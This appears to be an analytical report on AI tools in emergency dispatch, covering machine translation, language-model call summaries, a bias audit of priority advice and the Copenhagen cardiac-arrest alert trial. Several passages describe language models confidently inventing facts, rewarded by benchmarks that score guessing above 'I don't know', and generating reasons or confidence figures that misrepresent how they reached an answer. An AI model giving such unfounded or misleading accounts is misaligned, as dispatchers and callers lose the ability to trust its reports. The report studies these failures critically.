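The dispatcher's screen showed both the original text and the English translation. The person texting saw neither the English nor which language the software had detected, and got no notice that a machine was translating, so the exchange looked to them like texting another person.

This gave the information to the dispatcher, who was less able to use it than the caller. A dispatcher who cannot read Nepali gains little from seeing the Nepali text, whereas many immigrants know enough English to notice that "not breathing" has become "breathing". Court and colleagues therefore recommend showing both sides the translation and the detected language. A display can also translate the English back into the caller's language. Callers who know about the software can help improve its translations by writing whole words and avoiding slang.

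Court and colleagues accept that a notice takes time to read and could confuse a frightened person, and that this concern needs testing. A short notice such as "Automatic translation from Nepali. Please use short sentences" would take only a few seconds to read. If the software had detected the wrong language, the notice would arrive in that language, which would warn the caller that something was wrong.

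They also adapt guidance from the SAFE-AI Task Force, under which people could refuse machine interpreting or switch to a human at any point. That choice is of little use on a text line without human translators, but a centre could provide them. Police1's *Text-to-911 TechFest hosted on Google campus* describes a project supported by the US Department of Homeland Security that demonstrated human interpreters working alongside machine translation of 911 texts.

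### Interpreters: delay and availability

For voice calls, most centres phone a company that adds an interpreter to the line. All of Indiana's emergency centres have had such a service since 2019, according to WJTS (2022). In the first three years they used it for nearly 70 languages, though Spanish accounted for 91% of the interpreted calls. The Ohio centre used interpreters for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024, or 0.6%, although 6.4% of area residents over five speak English less than "very well". Some of these residents presumably managed in English or had a relative call, and some may not have called at all.

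The figures on delay come mainly from companies that market AI translation. 911Translate (2026), which offers it free to centres, claims that reaching an interpreter routinely takes 2 to 10 minutes, but gives no source. Carbyne compares an average English-language call of about two minutes with about six for a call that needs an interpreter. Waiting for the interpreter cannot explain all of that difference, because the interpreter also repeats everything each side says. If repetition alone doubled a two-minute call to four, connecting the interpreter and everything else would add only about two minutes. A machine that speaks its translations aloud also has to repeat everything.

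Carbyne also claims that its software cuts "time-to-translation" by up to 70%, and a New Orleans official repeats the figure in the company's announcement. CISA's statement that live translation makes call processing 70% faster may come from this claim. If so, CISA dropped the "up to" and applied a figure for translation time to the whole call.

Even without reliable figures, software clearly has an advantage in speed and capacity, since it can answer immediately and handle many conversations at the same time. Officials in Atlanta told CBS News, in *AI-powered 911 technology changing emergency response across metro Atlanta*, that their system could support dozens of voice translations and hundreds of text translations simultaneously, which would help if a disaster or a World Cup match produced a rush of calls.

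### Interpreters: errors

The most careful comparisons of machine and human translation use written hospital instructions, not emergency calls. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) compared Microsoft's Azure AI Translator with professional translators on 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families, each translated into four languages. Other professional translators scored 148 short sections without knowing which versions came from the machine. The table gives the share of sections with an error that the scorers expected to delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

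| Language | Machine | Professional translator |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The equal scores in Spanish are good evidence that machine translation can be useful, but they do not prove that it is as safe as professional translation. Martos and colleagues found at least one such error in 8 of the 34 machine-translated sets of instructions in Spanish, compared with 4 of the professionally translated sets. The difference was not statistically significant, but 34 sets are too few to rule out a real difference.

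The hospital had chosen a translation-only model partly because its informatics leaders feared that a large language model would hallucinate. But translation software can also invent words. When Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, ran a small experiment with interpreters there, both Google Translate and ChatGPT produced nonsensical phrases and made-up words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali.

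These rates do not apply directly to dispatch. The Ohio service also uses Azure, but perhaps not the same model. The hospital translated only out of English, while a dispatcher also needs translation into English, which is often easier for software. But callers text in slang, while hospital staff write in standard English. The human figures do not apply directly either, because professional document translators can reread and revise, and even an urgent job may take them 90 minutes or more, while a telephone interpreter has seconds and works through noise and crying. An interpreter can also stop and ask what the caller meant, which the Ohio software did not do.

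### The figures LanguageLine quotes

LanguageLine warns in *AI & 911 Dispatch* that up to 66% of machine-translated sets of emergency department instructions contained an inaccuracy and up to 6% contained an error that could cause harm. It credits these figures to an analysis in *BMJ Quality & Safety*. LanguageLine sells human interpreting to emergency centres, so it benefits if they distrust machine translation.

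The paper is *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), who tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate from English into Spanish, Chinese and Russian. In the summary on their laboratory's website, they report that at least 90% of sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese, with worse results in Russian. They give the same 6% ceiling for potential harm but call it low, and conclude that the tools may help in low-risk situations with professional oversight. They mention inaccuracies in full sets of instructions but give no percentage, so the summary does not confirm the 66% figure.

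However, the 66% is plausible even if most sentences are translated correctly. If each sentence has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, a ten-sentence document has a 65% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The words "up to" suggest that both of LanguageLine's figures describe the worst combination of tool and language. LanguageLine gives no error rate for its own interpreters, so its figures cannot show that using them would reduce a centre's mistakes.

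The two hospital studies report very different results for machine translation involving Chinese. They used different software, and the Seattle study scored whole sections while the other scored single sentences, which have less room for an error. The Seattle scorers also counted anything likely to delay care, which is a lower threshold than harm.

### When machine translation is better than the alternative

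Elaine Khoong, who co-wrote the BMJ Quality & Safety paper, argues in UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS* that the risk of a bad translation should be weighed against the risk of giving patients only English. In one study she cites, 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received written discharge instructions in that language. Kurtzman recounts Khoong's example of a patient with a neck injury who left the emergency department without understanding that the collar had to be worn, and later came back carrying it and the English instructions.

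In dispatch, her argument is strongest for someone who cannot safely speak, such as a woman hiding from an attacker. *Text to 911*, an advice page for Franklin County, which includes Columbus, explains that dispatchers do not automatically know where a texter is. The county also told residents that its translation services covered phone calls but not texts. An imperfect machine translation may be the woman's only way to explain where she is and what is happening.

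A fair comparison is between machine translation and what the centre would do without it, which depends on its staff and how quickly it can find help. A dispatcher who knows they cannot read a message can look for a bilingual colleague or send an officer to any address they recognise. A dispatcher who gets a fluent mistranslation sees no reason to do either.

The argument is much weaker when the caller can speak and an interpreter is available. US law requires emergency services to provide language access, so Court and colleagues treat a qualified interpreter as the proper baseline. They quote a local news report that callers could text in their own language "instead of relying on language interpreters". A Spanish speaker who did so would have given up the interpreter, and the dispatcher could not have heard distress or background noise. The centre prefers voice calls because dispatchers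 can hear these sounds, and it trains staff to ask texters to call if they safely can.

Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* that machine translation performs poorly in low-resource languages, where human translators are also scarce. A dispatch centre may therefore wait longest for an interpreter in the languages where it has the least reason to trust the software.

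If a human interpreter will take several minutes to connect, a centre can use machine translation in the meantime to ask for the address and whether the patient is breathing. Convey911's *ConveyConnect Launches AI Interpreter Built for 911 and Emergency Communications* (2026) advertises a voice interpreter in 26 languages with a one-touch switch to a human. The company recommends AI for routine, predictable exchanges and people for high-stakes calls. However, a dispatcher cannot apply that rule at the start of a call, because they need a translation to find out whether the call is routine. It would be safer to request the human interpreter immediately and release them if the matter proves minor.

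## Errors in call summaries and priority advice written by language models

After software turns a call into English text, a language model can summarize it in a note, choose an incident type or suggest a priority. Even with a perfect transcript, the model may write something the caller never said.

### From transcript to summary

Like a speech decoder, a large language model produces text one token at a time, but it works from written text instead of sound.

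1. The software assembles a prompt containing the instructions, any definitions the model needs, and the transcript so far.
2. The model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and adjusts each list according to the other tokens. This adjustment, called attention, lets the numbers for "knife" reflect the nearby words "he" and "last week".
3. From these numbers, the model calculates the probabilities for each new token of the output.
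4. The software copies the finished text into the CAD record or shows it to the dispatcher, and may repeat the process as the caller says more.

A language model generates a suggested priority the same way it generates a summary, but the output is shorter. For example, the prompt may define five priority levels and require the model to answer with one. If "unclear" is not on the list, the model will nearly always name a level, even when the caller has not said enough to justify any.

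No step in generating a summary checks it against the transcript. The transcript strongly influences which words the model is likely to produce, so most of a summary is usually right, but patterns the model learned in training also influence its word choice. Summarising also requires the model to drop words. Short qualifiers such as "last week", "I think" and "not" are easy to lose, and the sentence still reads well without them.

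### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to both stages of a model's training. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is true. They imagine a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random, plausible errors. Any language model can act as the judge if a tester counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Where the model judges badly, it must be giving too much probability to false statements, so it will sometimes write them. In symbols:

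error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. When plausible errors far outnumber valid statements, a model that misjudges 10% of statements will make errors in at least about 20% of what it writes, even if the training text contains no mistakes. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect the error rate to be at least the share of those facts that appeared only once in training.

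A language model cannot tell from patterns in its training text whether a particular man is holding a knife tonight. It can repeat what the caller says about a knife, but if she doesn't mention one, it can only write "unknown" or continue with whatever usually follows in similar text.

The second stage, post-training, is meant to make the model's answers more useful and truthful. Developers judge their progress largely by benchmark tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine marked answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

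Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. In an invented example, "armed" has a 60% chance of being correct. Under ordinary marking, the guess earns 0.6 points on average and "unknown" earns nothing. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the guess averages 0.6 − (0.4 × 9) = −3 points, and "unknown" becomes the better answer. They acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious, but in police dispatch, wrongly recording a man as unarmed may put officers in more danger than wrongly recording him as armed.

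Human preferences, like the benchmarks, encourage models to answer confidently. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A summary tool built on such a model may therefore be more likely to write a definite statement where a careful call-taker would write "caller unsure".

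The wording of a prompt can also lead a model to guess. Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, asked GPT-4o to summarise calls about suspected heart attacks and to give the number of minutes since the chest pain began. In 7 of the 31 summaries, the model inferred either the time of day or the time since the pain started, although nobody had stated it. The researchers suggest asking only for timing that the speakers explicitly discussed. A compulsory "weapon: yes/no" field on a dispatch form could lead to the same kind of error.

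### The dispute over better scoring

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better scoring would not solve the problem, because hallucination is built into the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer learns which words occur together but has no contact with the things they describe. Where it has little training text to draw on, it produces a plausible continuation and, they argue, cannot detect that it has done so. They believe that rewarding "I don't know" would only teach it another phrase to produce in certain contexts. They conclude that reliable abstention needs a separate program that checks each claim and blocks those it can't confirm.

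Kalai and colleagues' own proof derives errors from pretraining, so part of this reply is wrong to assume they blame scoring for all hallucinations. Ackermann and Emanuilov are also too quick to deny that a model has any usable signal of its own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. If a model's probabilities are higher when it is right, training can teach it to abstain when they are low, whether or not it "understands" the question.

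Their case for an outside check is more useful to an emergency centre. In their earlier experiments, a program that compared answers with a structured store of facts prevented every false answer. This shows that outside checking works when the facts are already on file, but it does not show that better training would fail. During an emergency call, no database records whether the man at the door has a knife, so a checking program could only compare the summary with the transcript. It would miss any error the speech recogniser had already made.

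*The System Hallucination Scale* also describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Even if the proof is right, it does not show how often a model will err on emergency calls. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) claims that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, which suggests that developers can lower the rate. However, OpenAI is describing its own product, and the claim is not about call summaries.

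### One wrong summary in the incident record

In an invented example, a woman calls 911 and says: "My ex is banging on my door. He had a knife last week. I can't see if he's got anything now." The transcript is correct, but the summary reads: "Ex-partner at door. Male armed with knife."

The model's summary dates the knife to tonight instead of last week and omits the caller's statement that she cannot see whether he has one now. A better summary would be "Knife seen last week. Caller cannot see if he has one now." It is slightly longer but gives officers a reason for caution without telling them something false.

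While asking the woman whether her back door is locked, the dispatcher glances at the summary and accepts it. The incident type in the CAD record changes from a domestic disturbance to a person with a weapon, which raises the priority. A second car leaves a burglary report to respond to the call. If the centre's software sends keyword alerts to responders, they may already have received one for "knife".

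The dispatcher then shortens the record for the radio to "Male with a knife, 412 Alder Street." The officers did not hear the call and have no reason to suspect that a model wrote the words "armed with". They arrive expecting an armed man, perhaps with their own weapons drawn, and one of them sees a dark object, a telephone, in the man's hand.

Research on human call-takers makes this last step plausible. Guey and colleagues, whose audit of language models appears below, cite Gillooly's 2022 finding that call-takers differ widely in how much risk they see in the same type of call, and that their judgement affects how officers perceive the scene. A summary written by a model could affect officers' perceptions in the same way.

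A later correction may not undo the damage. Suppose the woman looks through the window and says his hands are empty. The software can revise its summary in seconds, but the radio message has already gone out, so somebody must notice the change and broadcast it. If the original wording stays in the address history, it may also affect the response to the next call from that house.

### Four kinds of summary error

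A summary can contain several kinds of error, and a dispatcher needs to check for each kind differently. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Caller's words | Summary | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | "He's on the kitchen floor" | "Fell in kitchen" | The dispatcher treats a collapse as an injury |
| Omission | "She took some pills, and she's very sleepy" | "Patient very sleepy" | Nobody asks what she swallowed |
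| Lost negation | "He's not breathing" | "Patient breathing" | The patient gets no chest compressions |
| Lost uncertainty | "I think they've all got out" | "All occupants out" | Firefighters delay a search |

An error can belong to more than one of these types. The knife summary added a present threat by omitting the words "last week".

In the heart attack study, Wrenn and colleagues used 31 recorded calls in which one doctor arranged to transfer a patient to another doctor's hospital. Whisper transcribed the calls, and two junior doctors independently rated each of the language model's summaries after listening to the recording. Several times, a doctor said that a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the model recorded it as given. This error is dangerous because the next doctor might withhold the drug or misjudge the next dose. Two summaries put events in the wrong order.

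Many of the additions were inferences. For example, the model described a patient's circulation as stable or unstable from vital signs or a remark that the patient looked pale. The raters often considered these inferences medically reasonable but marked them as hallucinations because nobody had said them. Such inferences are riskier in an emergency call. If a caller says that a man is slurring his words and the model summarizes this as "intoxicated", the dispatcher may not think of a stroke.

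Clear fabrications were uncommon in the study, and the raters described more omissions, including missing laboratory results, relevant history and examination findings. Omissions are the hardest errors to spot because nothing in the summary points to them. A dispatcher can check "armed with knife" by searching the transcript for "knife", but to find a missing fact they must remember it or reread the whole call. A crew that has only the summary cannot make either check.

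The raters' disagreements fit this explanation. They gave the summaries an average of 4.6 out of 5, but their agreement beyond chance was only slight (a weighted kappa of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). The largest disagreements usually involved the same unusually thorough rater, whose comments were most often about missing information. Less thorough raters may not have noticed what was missing.

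These calls were also much easier to summarise than emergency calls. The speakers were doctors, the researchers had chosen recordings with complete clinical information, and the word error rate in the six transcripts they checked was only 1.6%. GPT-4o is an older model, and the team did not try to improve the prompt. The ratings do not measure how often the summaries contained errors, or how well a current model would summarise a call from a frightened person.

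*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested still older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on records of 100 hospital visits. It found that the models could write accurate summaries but were prone to hallucinating and leaving out relevant information. On average, the errors had a low potential for harm. However, a doctor's written note is a much tidier source than a call, and a low average doesn't rule out a few dangerous errors.

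None of these studies reports a measured error rate for a summary tool in use at an emergency centre, and neither does *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of 18 studies published since 2021. The review excluded preprints and conference papers and would not have covered vendors' private tests, so such figures may exist elsewhere. A centre considering a summary tool should ask the vendor for any error rates it has measured.

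### The audit of eleven models

Priority advice is easier to test than a summary because it is a single label. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person's apparent religion, gender or race changed the priority that language models gave to a police call.

The researchers wrote 15 pairs of invented 911 transcripts, five each for religion, race and gender. Both versions in a pair described the same incident. In the religion pairs, one version added an item of Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In the race pairs, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other did not mention race. In the gender pairs, one version changed a man to a woman. An interpreter prepared Mandarin versions with Chinese place names.

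Each of eleven models classified both versions of every call 30 times in each language, producing 19,800 outputs. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. Most were recent when the team ran the audit, though Mistral Large 2411 was already well over a year old, and developers have since released newer models.

The models chose from five levels adapted from the Police Priority Dispatch System, a protocol that many American centres use. OMEGA, the lowest, is for calls that need no officer, ALPHA is for routine matters, BRAVO is for past crimes and possible dangers that nobody has witnessed, DELTA is for violence in progress, and ECHO is for rare dangers that require specialists. Guey and colleagues numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and subtracted the average for one version of a call from the average for the other. A difference of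 0.2 could mean that one output in five moved by one level.

The demographic details made almost no difference when the call described violence in progress. The average absolute shift was 0.015 levels across six such calls, compared with 0.207 across the nine more ambiguous calls, such as those about loitering or an abandoned bag. All 34 cases in which a model shifted by half a level or more in one language came from the ambiguous calls.

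| Characteristic | Average shift in English | Average shift in Mandarin | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.082 |

These averages don't show whether the priority rose or fell, which varied from call to call. When a man left a backpack at a subway station and walked away, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority by 0.385 levels in English and 0.227 in Mandarin. When a man with a backpack stood near a monument for half an hour, the same kind of detail lowered it by 0.233 levels in English and 0.261 in Mandarin. A few models caused most of that fall. The priority Claude assigned dropped by 1.667 levels in English and by two levels in Mandarin, which is the distance from BRAVO to OMEGA.

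Gender had a more consistent effect when the person in danger was a woman. Reports of being followed home at night received a priority 0.267 levels higher in English and 0.368 higher in Mandarin if the person followed was a woman. Describing the follower as a Black man lowered the priority by 0.220 levels in English. The smaller fall in Mandarin was not statistically significant. Guey and colleagues raise overcorrection in safety training as a possible cause but could not test it. A model that overcorrects for racial stereotypes could leave a frightened caller waiting longer.

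The average shift also varied greatly between models, from 0.033 levels for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek. A small shift does not make a model accurate, because a model that rated every incident ALPHA would have a shift of zero.

Guey and colleagues designed the office hostage call as an ECHO incident, but they report that the models classified the calls about violence as DELTA. If ECHO was correct, the models consistently under-triaged the hostage call. The audit would not have counted this error because it measured only the difference between paired calls.

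The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of some results. The researchers set the models to choose the most probable token every time, so identical prompts should normally have produced identical answers. They varied only the opening and closing phrases of each call and used each of ten pairs of phrases three times, so the 30 runs were closer to ten separate tests. This matters less for the largest effects, such as the increase for the abandoned bag, which appeared in nine of the eleven models in English.

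Human dispatchers also have more trouble with ambiguous calls. A study by Simpson and Orosco of 515,155 police calls, cited by Guey and colleagues, found that dispatchers accurately classified 93% of calls about incidents in progress and 83% of the others. Irrelevant details influenced the models most in ambiguous calls, where a centre might hope a model would help most.

### Tests on simulated calls and hospital patients

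Simulations can show whether a model follows a dispatch procedure, but not how it handles real callers. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 calls, with one language model playing the caller and another the dispatcher, and four doctors rated the calls. To limit hallucination, the software sorted the complaint at each turn into one of 32 categories, such as chest pain, and gave the dispatcher model the relevant instructions.

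According to the doctors, the dispatcher model contacted the right outside services in 94% of calls, told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%, and gave advice in 91%. They mostly rated the advice as helpful. They gave the number of questions a middling score in 37% of calls. When the researchers reviewed failures, they found that in some calls the model asked too many questions or settled on the wrong complaint too early.

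The researchers did not ask the doctors whether each statement by the dispatcher model matched what the caller had said, so their questionnaire could not produce a hallucination rate. They also did not run the system without its reference material, so they could not measure how much that material helped. The doctors differed significantly on whether the model had contacted the right services, which makes the 94% figure less reliable.

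In the journal version, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain that they based the 100 calls on 50 hospital patients, with two kinds of caller for each patient, and used no real emergency calls in the evaluation. The simulated callers produced text, so the calls had no background noise or transcription errors. The researchers calculated response times from the dialogue instead of timing the software. The results support using DispatchMAS to rehearse calls and test protocols, but not to advise dispatchers during real calls.

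Lee, Kim and Chang found only one other dispatch study that used a language model. In it, GPT-4o Mini, another older model, chose the most urgent of several ambulance requests, which were also invented scenarios. It agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time overall and 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous. As in the police audit, the model was more dependable on cases that people also found clear.

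*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models from 2025 with doctors' decisions on 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The two best, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same urgency level as the doctors 61.7% of the time, while GPT-5 Instant performed poorly. A disagreement is not always the model's mistake. However, these models had patient records from a hospital where staff could examine the patient, while a dispatcher has only the caller's account.

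Researchers have also begun to use real speech. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used recorded conversations between emergency department staff and patients because most earlier studies had relied on simulated cases. These conversations also took place face to face and covered only non-critical triage.

### Stated reasons and confidence

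Some tools can display a reason beside a suggested priority, such as "BRAVO: suspicious person, no weapon seen". The model generates this reason the same way as any other text, so it may not show how the model chose the priority. If the model writes the priority first, it then writes a reason that fits it. If the model writes the reason first, the reason can influence the priority, but so can every other word in the transcript, including words that the reason does not mention.

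The prompt in the police audit told the models to judge only what had happened and whether there was a suspect or immediate danger, yet a hijab or a Muslim name still changed some of their answers. The prompt asked for only a priority level, but some models added an explanation. If a model had written "man loitering near monument, no threat made", the explanation might have been true, but a dispatcher would still not have known that the man's appearance had lowered the priority. Changing one detail and running the call again gives better evidence of what affects the output than asking the model to explain its answer.

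A percentage can mislead in a similar way, because a model that writes "95% confident" has generated the number as text, and it need not match the probabilities inside the model or the share of similar answers that prove correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Vempala (2025), one of Kalai's co-authors, argues in a talk that post-training destroys the calibration a model has after pretraining, because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

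Software can read the model's internal probability for each label instead of the percentage the model writes. This may be more informative. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on multiple-choice questions, which is some reason for optimism because choosing one of five priorities is a similar task. But the probabilities would still need testing against the outcomes of real calls. They also don't account for errors in the transcript. If the speech recogniser has dropped "not" from "he's not breathing", the model may assign a very high probability to the wrong priority, because that priority is correct for the words it received.

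## Predictive alerts and risk scores, and what happened when dispatchers received them

A predictive model gives the dispatcher a flag or a score instead of sentences. Its errors are easier to count than those of a summary, because a crew or a hospital eventually finds out whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. Predictive tools are the only kind tested in randomised trials with working dispatchers, according to the September 2026 review by Lee and colleagues. There have been two such trials, one in Copenhagen and one in Sweden.

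### How the Copenhagen model raised an alert

Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year, used software from the Danish company Corti. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues trained the software on recordings of calls from 2014, as they describe in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (2019). Each recording was labelled with whether the patient had been in cardiac arrest, and the model learned which patterns of words tended to accompany cardiac arrest.

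On a live call, the software worked as follows.

1. It converted the conversation so far into text.
2. Every second, it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said up to that point.
3. It compared the probability with a threshold that the service had fixed in advance.
4. If the probability was above the threshold, it could show the dispatcher an alert.

In an invented example, the probability might be 1% when a woman says that her husband has fallen, 10% when she adds that he won't wake up, and above the threshold when she mentions a strange snoring noise. Recalculating every second allows an early alert, but it also creates many chances for a false one during each call.

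Emergency Medical Services Copenhagen's trial registration, *Machine learning assisted recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, gives the text of the alert as "Suspect cardiac arrest". The alert appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen. The published descriptions mention no accompanying reason or probability. If dispatchers were shown neither, the alert was opaque.

The model flagged 84.1% of the 918 cardiac arrests in the 2014 recordings, while the dispatchers who took those calls had recognised 72.5%. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. It flagged 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed, and missed 10 that they had recognised. In those 117 calls, dispatchers had asked about consciousness less often than usual, and more of the callers could not get to the patient. An alert might therefore have helped most when the questioning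 had gone wrong, but recordings cannot show how dispatchers would have responded to one.

### Why most alerts were false

The service then ran the same model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019, as Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, report. The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned cardiac arrests confirmed by a national registry. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%, which gives:

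True alerts = 1,110 × 0.850 ≈ 944

False alerts = (169,049 − 1,110) × 0.026 ≈ 4,370

Positive predictive value = 944 ÷ (944 + 4,370) ≈ 18%

The researchers counted 4,283 false alerts among the calls in the trial, and rounding of the specificity could account for the difference. When dispatchers suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, far more often than the alerts were, but they recognised only 77.5% of all arrests.

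The model's positive predictive value was higher on the 2014 recordings, at 20.9%, although its sensitivity and specificity were almost the same. The difference arose because cardiac arrests made up 0.85% of calls in 2014 but 0.66% in the trial. This share would be even lower at an American centre that also answers police and fire calls. If cardiac arrests were 0.2% of its calls, only about 6% of the same model's alerts would be correct.

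Some statistics also look better because cardiac arrests are rare. In a later analysis of the Copenhagen model's errors, summarised by Lee and colleagues, 99.9% of the calls the model did not flag were not arrests. A program that never raised an alert would have scored 99.3% on the trial's calls. The same analysis linked the model's misses to misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers. Human call-takers often make errors for the same reasons, so the model is a weak safeguard against some of the mistakes they are most likely to make.

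Of the 4,283 false alerts, 2,764 were for calls that already received the full response that the service sends to a cardiac arrest, which suggests that many of these patients were seriously ill even though the alerts were false.

### What moving the threshold changes

A centre that raises the alert threshold will get fewer false alerts but miss more cardiac arrests. *Machine learning can support dispatchers* (Byrsell, Claesson and Ringh, 2021) tested a Swedish model at several false-positive rates, which made it flag arrests more or less readily. The table applies three settings to the Copenhagen calls. Only the middle row uses measured accuracy; the sensitivities and specificities in the other two are invented.

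| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (invented) | 92% | 94% | 1,021 | 10,076 | 9% |
| As used in Copenhagen | 85.0% | 97.4% | 944 | 4,366 | 18% |
| Higher (invented) | 70% | 99.5% | 777 | 840 | 48% |

Moving from the middle setting to the lower one would add 77 true alerts and about 5,700 false ones, or more than 70 false alerts for each additional true alert. The same trade-off arises without software. The English study *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* concluded that adding more trigger terms to the existing dispatch protocol would increase false-positive dispatches and harm the ambulance service's overall performance.

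The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability of an arrest, *M* the harm from missing one, and *F* the harm from responding when there is none. Treating the call as an arrest is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a centre considers a missed arrest 50 times as bad as an unnecessary response, it should respond whenever the probability of arrest is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. This rule requires a calibrated model. If the model gives a probability of 2% when the true figure is 0.2%, the centre would send ambulances to the wrong patients.

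Blomberg and colleagues estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every alert in the trial, including those the software hid. They would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Many people would accept that trade-off for a condition in which minutes decide survival, but the average does not show the busy evenings when no ambulance is left for the next caller. The protocol also required a physician-staffed vehicle, and there are presumably far fewer of those.

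### The Copenhagen trial

The trial tested whether dispatchers recognised more cardiac arrests when they saw the alerts. The model flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were eligible. The software showed the alert for 2,581 of these calls, chosen at random, and hid it for the other 2,661. It recorded the time of each alert in both groups. Dispatchers did not know which group a call was in unless an alert appeared.

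The researchers then removed the 4,283 false alerts and 305 other calls, such as repeat calls about the same patient and calls where someone had already begun resuscitation. That left 654 confirmed arrests for the main analysis. Removing the false alerts makes sense for measuring how often dispatchers recognise real arrests, but it means the main result does not cover any harm that false alerts caused.

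| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of the differences was statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition). However, the 95% interval for the change in recognition, calculated from the published counts, runs from about −1.6 to +6.8 percentage points, so the alerts could have had a worthwhile benefit or none. The evidence that they did not improve speed is stronger, because the two averages were almost identical.

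The software was offline for about a quarter of the service's 226,130 calls because its servers were too small. The outages affected arrests and other calls at the same rate, so they did not bias the comparison, but they made the model less useful. A model that detects 85% of arrests when it is running, and runs for 75% of calls, detects about 64% of arrests overall, which is fewer than the dispatchers recognised. Any centre that buys such a tool has to plan for outages.

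The protocol, *Randomized clinical trial of machine learning assisted recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, dates from August 2019, eleven months after enrolment began, and the researchers registered the trial the same month. Late registration makes it harder to check whether they changed the main outcome after enrolment began. This would matter more if they had reported a success.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

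Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result mainly to dispatchers not acting on the alerts, but the trial's design also left little room for improvement.

The trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, which were also easier than average for people to recognise. Dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of them, so even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points. Yet the researchers had sized the trial to detect a 10-point difference, based on the gap between the model and dispatchers in their earlier study. That gap applied to all arrests, including those the model missed, so it was the wrong basis for estimating how much alerts could improve recognition among flagged calls.

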